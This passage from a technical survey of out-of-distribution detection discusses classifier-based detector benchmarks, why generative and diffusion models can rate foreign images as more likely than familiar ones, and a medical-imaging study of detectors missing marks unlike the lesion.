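| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

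ASH-B beats the MSP baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores improves on MSP by as much as one point. Nearest-neighbour distance, which did best in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, comes last on ImageNet-OOD. A ranking of detectors evidently holds only for the kind of difference it was measured on.

The third column is below 50% throughout, so every score tends to rank a cartoon of a known class as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP is the least affected. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky illustrate this with a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier recognized with almost 100% confidence. The energy score, ViM and a third method all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the photograph, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence,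 but ViM ranked it as more familiar than only 61.6% of the unknown images.

The detectors were also tested on untrained networks with random parameters. Such a network has no familiar data, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and accepted noisy ones. On trained networks, they may therefore be responding partly to a property of the images that is unrelated to training.

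MSP leads in the fourth column, which matters most to someone who wants to avoid wrong answers. The largest logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting unknown classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting wrong answers. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the discrepancy to misclassified ImageNet images. The largest logit ranks the unknown images about where MSP does, but it gives higher scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. This counts as an improvement when only new classes matter, because fewer familiar images are flagged as unknown, but it makes the classifier's errors harder to catch.

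How to judge these results depends on which shifts a detector should flag. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses full-spectrum evaluation, which counts renditions and corrupted photographs of known classes as familiar and penalizes a detector for flagging them. Li and colleagues count such images as OOD. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs derived from image captions. Its confidence scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs as familiar, no better than chance. But the pairs carry the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have judged many of them correctly, and accepting those would be a success under full-spectrum evaluation.

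Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a 2023 audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that more than half of the images in some popular OOD collections showed objects from known classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. Some of the "striped" textures may have this problem, if they show a zebra's stripes. Balachandran, an independent researcher, found an extreme case while testing a detector on scanned documents. The AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the "unknown" class was office memos and the network had been trained on memos. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

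*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) uses mislabelled images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but was labelled "electric ray". A recent effort to relabel all 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, with a third for disagreements, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. Because these images came through ImageNet's own collection process, a detector cannot pick them out by a difference in source.

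Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight strong classifiers. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, for a classifier built on DINOv3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. For a ResNet-50, the lowest was 80.2%. No combination fell below 51%, even with the addition of image-and-text models given special lists of wrong answers to choose from. These images are an unusually severe test, though. A human checker once mistook each of them for a known class, and in more than half the object is closely related to the class on its label, such as another breed or a neighbouring species. The 64% figure therefore applies to the hardest unknown classes and should not be expected for unknown classes in general.

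### Wrong question or imperfect proxy?

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Detectors of this kind determine whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. No adjustment to the score can fix this, they argue, and the field needs methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input is OOD.

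As a point of logic this is correct, but it proves a good deal more than they need. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. The right-hand side contains $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, the distribution of the unknown inputs, which nobody has. Any detector built from familiar data alone must put some assumption in its place, and Li and colleagues show that generative models, which estimate $p(x\mid\text{ID})$ directly, do not get around this either. If answering a substitute question is disqualifying, it disqualifies every such detector, the good ones included. The useful thing to ask about a substitute is how closely it tracks the real thing, and that is a matter for experiment.

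In these experiments, the detectors' scores track novelty fairly well on average. An AUROC of 80% on ImageNet-OOD, where style gives few clues, is far from perfect but well above chance. AUROC also rises when the encoder improves, as the results of Fort and colleagues and the scaling comparison both show. Neither result would be expected if the scores were unrelated to novelty. The oracle results suggest that much of the remaining error comes from how the detectors weight features. Balachandran reports a similar gap on other data. Across 19 test settings, a linear classifier with access to labelled outliers separated known from unknown with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it. This single-author work deserves limited weight because it mostly concerns a detector that Balachandran found to be no better than the baselines, but it agrees with what Li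 and colleagues measured. Since much of the error comes from poor use of information already in the features, these detectors are better described as imperfect proxies for novelty.

These detectors' errors cluster by class, so repeated measurement doesn't reduce them as it would the scattered errors of an ordinary instrument. If a detector for a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks accepts one dog as familiar, it tends to accept other dogs too, and a thousand photographs of dogs give hardly more warning than one. Engineers can't correct the weighting in advance, because the directions that expose one unknown class hide another. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will handle the next unknown class. For recent detectors, the share of unknown images accepted as familiar ranges from about 12% on iNaturalist to 64% on the mislabelled images inside ImageNet,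 and nothing in the training data shows where in that range a particular new class will fall.

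## Generative models that rate foreign images as more likely than their own

A classifier can ignore details that don't help it tell its known classes apart, but a generative model trained on the same images without labels has to account for every pixel. It outputs a probability density $p(x)$, which must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) notes that the model therefore cannot raise the likelihood of every image at once. Maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training images also brings the model closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution that produced them. A low density should then mean that the training distribution rarely produces such an image, which is almost the definition of an OOD input.

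### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea in 2018, mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of latent numbers $z = f(x)$. Training makes these numbers resemble draws from a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then exactly

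$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how likely the latent values are. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They then compared each model's likelihood for images like those it was trained on with its likelihood for foreign images of the same size. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image), so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

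| Model trained on | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

The model encodes the house-number images in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions this comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns an average house-number image roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of an average photograph. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain the gap. A detector that flags low-density images would do worse than guessing here.

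The effect is not symmetric, as a Glow model trained on SVHN does not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than its own. But other pairs of datasets also show it. A model trained on celebrity faces rates SVHN's house numbers as more likely than faces, and one trained on ImageNet rates house numbers and, by a smaller margin, both CIFAR datasets as more likely than ImageNet images. Two other kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, behave like Glow. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged.

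Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The latent numbers of SVHN images had a slightly lower density than those of photographs, as they should, but the volume term more than cancelled the difference. When they retrained Glow with a volume term that is the same for every image, however, it still rated SVHN images as more likely than photographs.

### Simple images

The highest likelihood of all went to images of one uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. This suggests that simplicity drives the result. Nalisnick and colleagues made the idea precise for two image distributions with the same mean $x_0$. If $p^*$ is the training distribution and $q$ the foreign one, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$, then to second order

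$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

Near a peak the second derivative is negative, so data that vary less around the peak have a higher average log-density. For the constant-volume Glow, the measured variances give

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \ge 0,$$

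where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, the three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, and each $\alpha$ depends on the model's weights. No choice of weights can make the sum negative. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

The explanation predicts that pulling every pixel value towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, because it shrinks the variance. The likelihood did rise, for both photographs and house numbers. However, the explanation relies on a crude approximation, and this version of the approximation covers only flows with a constant volume term.

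Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single-peaked Gaussian used for the latent numbers. When they used a mixture with several peaks instead, the likelihood of the foreign images fell on both pairs in the table above. This is consistent with the variance argument, because the inequality holds for any latent density whose logarithm is concave, and a density with several separate peaks does not meet that condition.

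### Density and typicality

In many dimensions, samples may almost never fall where the density is highest. Take a standard Gaussian in $D = 3{,}072$ dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, which is largest at $r=0$. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D} \approx 78$. Samples therefore lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ units from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nearly all of them are in a thin shell, although the density at the origin is $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$, times higher than in the shell. This happens because the volume available at radius $r$ grows as $r^{D-1}$, which outweighs the lower density.

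If the foreign data come from a Gaussian with the same centre and 90% of the spread in every coordinate, they lie about 49.9 units from the origin, and their log-density is higher by 292 on average. A density score then ranks practically every foreign sample as more familiar than every genuine one, giving an AUROC near zero. This reversal depends on the high dimension, since the same reduction in spread in a single dimension would give an AUROC of 0.47, close to chance.

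Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, took this to be the cause of the 2018 result. Familiar inputs should belong to the model's typical set, which need not coincide with its region of highest density. For $N$ inputs, the typical set contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\left|\, H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon,$$

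where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, so that $-H$ is the average log-density of its samples. A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as inputs whose likelihood is too low. It would catch the shrunken Gaussian easily, and it detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases from 2018. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built a different test on the same distinction. From its success they infer that a model can fail the old likelihood test without being a bad model of its data.

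### What a flow learns to predict

Typicality explains how a foreign image can have a high density, but not why a trained network assigns one to house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues look for the reason in the architecture, arguing that the training objective alone does little to determine the density of unseen images. The objective is maximized when all the density sits on the training images, but such a model would reject even new photographs from the same source. Below that maximum, infinitely many models have the same training likelihood but distribute the remaining density differently over unseen images. Which of these models training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies built into the architecture and the training procedure.

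Glow and the similar RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of its input, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})},$$

where neural networks compute $s$ and $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer contributes the sum of the entries of $s$ to the volume term, so training rewards a large $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies whatever remains of $x_{\text{change}} + t$, and large latent numbers are improbable under the Gaussian. The layer can have it both ways only if $-t$ is an accurate prediction of $x_{\text{change}}$. Likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict some of the pixels from the others. If it can halve its prediction error, it can double $e^s$ at no cost and gain one bit per predicted value. On this rough reckoning,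 a gap of 1.075 bits would correspond to errors about half as large on house numbers as on photographs.

The usual masks hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP model trained only on images of clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. When they switched to masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image, the first layer predicted poorly, as expected. The second and third layers were nearly perfect, even on digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second decoded it.

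Flows have enough capacity to tell datasets apart, since they learned to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to. Flows trained in the ordinary way also separated datasets better when the researchers narrowed the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, or used features from an image-recognition network instead of pixels. These interventions are stronger evidence than the visualizations because changing the suspected cause changed the effect. PixelCNN has no coupling layers, but it also predicts each pixel from earlier ones, so it may have a similar bias.

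### A perfect density model

If the architecture is at fault, a better one might solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with the exact density of the data offers no guarantee, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Under an invertible change of coordinates $f$,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

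Density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where it compresses it. Under a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.0044 at $x=3$. Replacing each point with the share of the distribution below it moves these two points to 0.5 and 0.9987, and the density at both becomes 1. The data are the same, but the density is now uniform, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can distinguish the centre from the tail.

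Le Lan and Dinh prove two further results under mild conditions. First, for any continuous score that stays above some positive constant, there are coordinates in which every point's density equals its score, even if the score ranks anomalies as the most regular inputs. Second, in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen familiar point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the latent variables follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to identify anomalies.

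These coordinates are contrived, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixels are not a natural choice either, because cameras, image processing and downsampling have already transformed the scene in ways nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. They also construct a failure in ordinary colour values. Almost all pixels are close to black and spread over a range of shades, while about one in a thousand is white and falls in a range a thousand times smaller, so black and white have equal density. A density score accepts the white pixels, which anyone looking at the picture would pick out, and flags one particular dark grey.

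None of this proves that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would rate house numbers as more likely than its own photographs. Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work that attributes the 2018 result to estimation error by assuming that familiar and foreign images never overlap. The Glow figures show how heavily that conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose that one in a million images from CIFAR-10's source were a house number. The correct density of such an image would be a millionth of its density under SVHN alone, a loss of 20 bits. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for its own test images, against 3.464 for photographs under the CIFAR-10 model. If both figures are close to the true values, house numbers have an advantage of about 4,300 bits, so even after losing 20, these very rare images would have a far higher density under a perfect model than ordinary photographs.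 They would have a lower density only if their share of the source were practically zero, and 50,000 training images cannot establish that.

### Density and the probability of being foreign

In Bayes' rule, the evidence that an input is OOD is the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x\mid\text{ID})$, and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with familiar data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The log of the ratio is

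$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})} = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2} = 2x-2.$$

The points $3$ and $-3$ have the same density under the familiar distribution, but if both sources are equally common, the odds that the input is OOD are about 55 to 1 at $x=3$ and 1 to 3,000 at $x=-3$. Using the correct density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar data at $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$ detects OOD inputs better as $\mu$ moves towards $-\infty$. Its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible for this pair of distributions, even though its fit to the familiar data worsens without limit.

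The example is sound but somewhat favours the bad model, which outperforms the correct density only when the OOD data lie on the right. If they came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, the bad model's AUROC would fall towards 0.079, while the correct density would still score 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where the unfamiliar inputs will appear has good reason to prefer the correct density.

Real models show the same tension. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then degraded the fit in steps by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity. The likelihood of familiar data fell at every step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Among RealNVP models trained on faces, those that assigned faces the lowest likelihood detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point, higher likelihood on faces went with worse detection.

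This happens partly because a density model records distinctions that its users don't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common in it, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures the breeds will rate any dog as far less likely than any cat. For someone who wants to detect other species, only the overall frequencies of cats and dogs matter.

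### Three repairs

Likelihood-ratio methods score an input by $p(x)/p_{\text{BG}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{BG}}$ is a chosen background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates. They add that using density alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform background. In Ren and colleagues' version, as summarized by Kirichenko and colleagues, a second model captures background statistics that would otherwise dominate the likelihood. This assumes that foreign images share those statistics and differ in other ways. If a foreign image differs mainly in its background, dividing by $p_{\text{BG}}(x)$ would remove much of the evidence that it is foreign.

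Complexity corrections, which Kirichenko and colleagues credit to Serrà and colleagues, adjust the likelihood for how simple the image is. Suppose a flow uses 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while an ordinary image compressor uses 5.0 and 3.0. The flow uses 1.5 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor on the photograph but only 0.6 fewer on the house number, so the corrected score rates the photograph as more familiar. A compressor that uses $L$ bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of about $2^{-L}$, so the correction is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model. The correction helps little when familiar and foreign images are equally complex.

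Typicality tests assume that foreign images have an unusual likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that they fail if the model gives foreign images and its own similar likelihoods. Averaging over a batch of $N$ inputs makes the test more sensitive, but only if the whole batch comes from one source, which they consider unrealistic in most applications. Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on what one measures. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies $\sqrt{3072}$ units from the origin, so its distance and density are typical. But the average of its coordinates is 1, whereas a random sample's average is almost always within 0.06 of zero.

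### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise. An obvious way to score an input is by its reconstruction error, which is measured by adding noise to the input, letting the model remove it, and comparing the result with the original. Li and colleagues tested a closely related score, the diffusion loss, on a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. The score detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored the texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

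*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why a denoiser can have lower error on foreign images than on familiar ones. For the best possible denoiser, the average error on foreign images minus the average error on familiar ones equals a mismatch term, which is never negative, plus the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise. If the foreign images are easy enough, this difference is negative and outweighs the mismatch term. In one dimension, for example, suppose the familiar data are the points $-1$ and $1$, and the foreign data are the point 0. Under heavy noise, the input gives little information about which familiar point it came from, so the denoiser outputs a value near their average, 0. Its error is then close to 1 on familiar inputs and close to 0 on foreign ones. Under light noise it outputs $-1$ or $1$, so its error is higher on foreign inputs.

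In this example, the denoiser's uncertainty remains informative at every noise level, because an input near 0 could have come from either point. *EigenScore*, a 2025 method, uses such uncertainty as its score, measured as the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one. Javid and colleagues' method, DUO, adds the reconstruction error to a measure of how strongly features inside the denoiser respond to small changes in the input. The table gives AUROCs from their comparison, with the familiar dataset named first. The last column is the average over 12 pairs of datasets.

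| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
| The same with complexity correction | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.576 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
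| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

The pair that caused the trouble in 2018 is close to solved. Plain reconstruction error reaches 0.944 on it, and DUO reaches 0.986. DUO averages 0.999 when the familiar data are high-resolution photographs of faces and the foreign data are animal faces and microscope images. DUO's inventors ran the comparison, though they tuned nothing on the foreign datasets. On 11 of the 12 pairs, some older method beats DUO or comes within 0.02 of it, but no single older method does so on all of them. The complexity correction made the diffusion likelihood slightly worse at detecting foreign images.

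DUO still relies on an assumption about what foreign images will be like. Javid and colleagues choose which layer of the denoiser to measure by rotating and flipping familiar images and finding the layer that best separates these from the originals. This works if novelty disturbs the features roughly as a rotation does. That assumption evidently fails when the familiar data is CIFAR-100 and the foreign images are celebrity faces, where DUO's AUROC is 0.544. DiffPath, an older diffusion method in the same comparison, scores 0.887 on that pair, but with SVHN as the familiar data it scores 0.328 on the same faces, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

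New classes of similar-looking objects remain hard to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, DUO reaches 0.657, while the pretrained classifier of Fort and colleagues reached 0.96. The comparison favours the classifier because its pretraining had already covered such classes, whereas DUO's diffusion model learned only from unlabelled CIFAR-100 pictures. A density model does not discard information merely because class labels do not require it, as a classifier tends to, but its training does not prioritise the difference between a dog and a wolf over the difference between a plain background and a busy one.

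## Medical-image detectors that miss marks unlike the lesion

Medical images often look unfamiliar to a classifier even though the diagnosis is unchanged, for example when someone has drawn on the skin around a mole or smoke drifts in front of an endoscope. These are covariate shifts, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag them. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that it should, because hospitals rarely have enough varied data to train a classifier that can handle every scanner and stain. They tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, and concluded that the detector that performs best on ordinary photographs will probably not be the best one for medical images.

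In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) investigated why a detector catches some foreign marks and misses others. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The lesion is the region of interest, the part of the picture that carries the diagnosis, and its average colour is reddish brown. They excluded photographs containing rulers, ink or colour charts (coloured patches beside the lesion) from the training data, then used those with ink or charts as the OOD inputs. The marks affect the classifier, whose accuracy was 90.8% on clean photographs and 74.3% on the OOD ones, according to the slides for their conference talk.

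With Mahalanobis distance as the score, ink was easier to detect when it resembled a lesion, although one would expect a mark to be easier to detect the less it resembles anything in the training data. The AUROC was 77.0% for red ink, which resembles a lesion, and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink. Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many of them failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more readily if it resembles what they are watching.

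The effect occurs only with marks that are already hard to detect. Colour charts covering more than a tenth of the picture gave a nearly perfect AUROC in every colour, so Anthony and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

### Recolouring the marks, and the heart

The study sorted 11,355 images from public datasets by the colour of the mark. It measured similarity by the straight-line distance between the average colours of the mark and the lesions, using red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. Orange, red and yellow charts are 43 to 86 units from the lesion colour and count as similar. White, black, green and blue charts are 100 to 130 units away and count as dissimilar.

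Red marks may be easier to detect than black ones in real photographs for reasons other than colour. For example, a clinic that uses red charts might also have a better camera. To test this, Anthony and colleagues made counterfactual images, in which they changed the colour of the chart but kept its texture and everything around it. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. If the clinic or the camera had caused the original difference, the photographs that were easier to detect before the swap should have stayed easier. Instead, the charts that now had the lesion's colour were easier to detect. Mahalanobis distance reached 96.1% on these charts and 93.8% on the black ones. All 30 post-hoc detectors (those that work on an already trained classifier) did worse on the black charts.

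Another possible explanation is that a black chart may be more familiar to the network than a brown one in an unusual place, because hair and the dark corners of many skin photographs are also black. A second experiment, on chest X-rays, helps to rule this out because it changes the region of interest and keeps the marks the same. The classifier had to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. The foreign marks were squares covering 1% of the image, with brightness from +3 to −3 on a normalized scale. Going from the brightest square to the darkest lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 6.31% on average. Anthony and colleagues then scaled the brightness of the heart region by one third in every training image and trained new networks. With these networks, the dark squares were easier to detect, and going from the darkest to the brightest lowered the AUROC by 4.28%.

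Dark squares became easier to detect when the hearts were darkened, even though this put more dark pixels into the training data. If familiarity made a mark hard to detect, the squares should have become harder to detect. This is the study's best evidence that the region of interest matters, although it covers only one detector and artificial squares.

### How large the drop is

The full comparison covers 40 detectors in 3,795 settings, on three architectures: ResNet18, the older convolutional network VGG16, and a vision transformer. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 networks for each result. Feature-based detectors, such as Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on average when the marks were unlike the lesion. Confidence-based detectors, which use the network's output or the layer just before it, lost 1.5 points. Five methods that change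 how the classifier is trained lost 6.5 points, and five that use a separate model lost 6.8.

These averages combine results for ink and colour charts. The two largest families look different when the ResNet18 results are split by benchmark. The table shows the average drop in AUROC, in percentage points, from similar to dissimilar marks.

| Family | Ink | Colour charts | Recoloured charts |
|---|---|---|---|
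| Feature-based (17 methods) | 12.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Confidence-based (13 methods) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

On the charts, the two families lose about the same amount. The apparent weakness of feature-based detectors comes entirely from the ink photographs, and only 22 of those show red ink alone, against 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. Anthony and colleagues report a highly significant difference between red and green ink ($p = 3.28 \times 10^{-6}$), but their test compares 25 networks that all scored the same 22 red and 22 green photographs. It therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on the random start of training, but not that it would hold for another 22 photographs with red ink. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 77% measured on 22 unusual images has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 13-point gap for Mahalanobis distance is suggestive but far from certain.

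The charts are a much larger sample, with 947 pictures in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, and the effect in them is small. For Mahalanobis distance, it is 1.3 points with ResNet18 and 0.3 with each of the other two architectures. Two industrial datasets, of pills and metal nuts marked with ink, add little evidence because they contain only 34 marked images in total. The two ink colours on the nuts are also almost equally far from the colour of the metal (41 and 45 units), and the supplement labels blue as the similar colour in one table and black in another.

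Anthony and colleagues report these figures for the setting that worked best on each type of mark, often a particular layer of the network, so a detector whose settings were fixed in advance would usually do worse. They also show that at some layers of ResNet18, red ink is no easier to detect than purple or black.

A diffusion model that scores pictures by reconstruction error was the only method with no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. It never uses the classifier, so it should not be more sensitive to marks the colour of a lesion. But two other methods that train a separate model on the pictures, also without using the diagnosis, do show a drop. Either the lesions dominate what these models learn about skin photographs, or something besides the region of interest makes the red-ink pictures easier to detect.

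### Colour in feature space

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how feature-based scores weight different directions. They applied principal component analysis to the features of the training images to find perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and the variance $\lambda_k$ of the features along each. Mahalanobis distance measures a displacement relative to the spread in its direction. If the colour of a mark mostly moves the features in directions of high variance, even a very strange colour adds little to the score, although the difference is still present in the encoder's features.

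To test this, they measured how well each direction separates similar marks from dissimilar ones. If $A_k$ is the AUROC of that separation along $v_k$, its sensitivity to colour is

$$I_k = \max(A_k,\, 1-A_k),$$

which is 0.5 for a direction that carries no information about the colour and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Across the directions of an early ResNet18 layer, $I_k$ and $\log \lambda_k$ had a rank correlation of 0.47. Directions of high variance do tend to be the ones sensitive to colour, though only moderately.

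The discount can explain the reversal only if red ink also moves the features further than black ink does in some direction of low variance. If both inks moved the features in the same direction and black ink moved them further, black ink would still have the higher score, however heavily the detector discounted that direction. Suppose instead that the features vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another. Black ink that moves them 15 units in the first direction adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the squared distance, while red ink that moves them 3 units in the second adds $3^2 = 9$. A network trained on reddish lesions may well have features that respond in this way to anything reddish, but the correlation does not show that it does.

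### Removing the colour directions

The remedy follows from this account. Anthony and colleagues took the five directions with the highest $I_k$, which they call the nuisance subspace, and removed them from the features before computing the score. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new features are

$$z_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,z.$$

They used the colour charts to find the directions and tested the result on ink. The table gives the AUROC on ink as a percentage. FeatureNorm and NAN both use the size of the feature vector, and XOOD-M is another feature-based method.

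| Score | Similar, before | Dissimilar, before | Similar, after | Dissimilar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1 | 52.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| NAN | 75.6 | 48.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| XOOD-M | 80.8 | 63.9 | 68.5 | 61.0 |

For the first three scores, the gap nearly closes and detection of red ink stays the same. Directions found with one kind of mark also help with another, which counts in the method's favour. The Mahalanobis AUROC on dissimilar ink rises by 12 points, a surprisingly large gain from removing five directions that add almost nothing to the distance. In those directions, the photographs with dark ink probably lay closer to the average than ordinary photographs do, so including them made detection worse.

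However, the remedy is sensitive to how many directions are removed. The Mahalanobis AUROC on dissimilar ink is only 67.0% with two removed, 59.4% with ten, and 47.0% with twenty, which is no better than guessing. Anthony and colleagues compared these settings on the ink photographs themselves, so the result for five directions is probably somewhat optimistic. The method also requires example images with foreign marks in several colours.

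Randomly varying the colours of the training images, a common way to make a network less sensitive to colour, narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others. The strong version lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 5.5 points.

### What it means for a clinic

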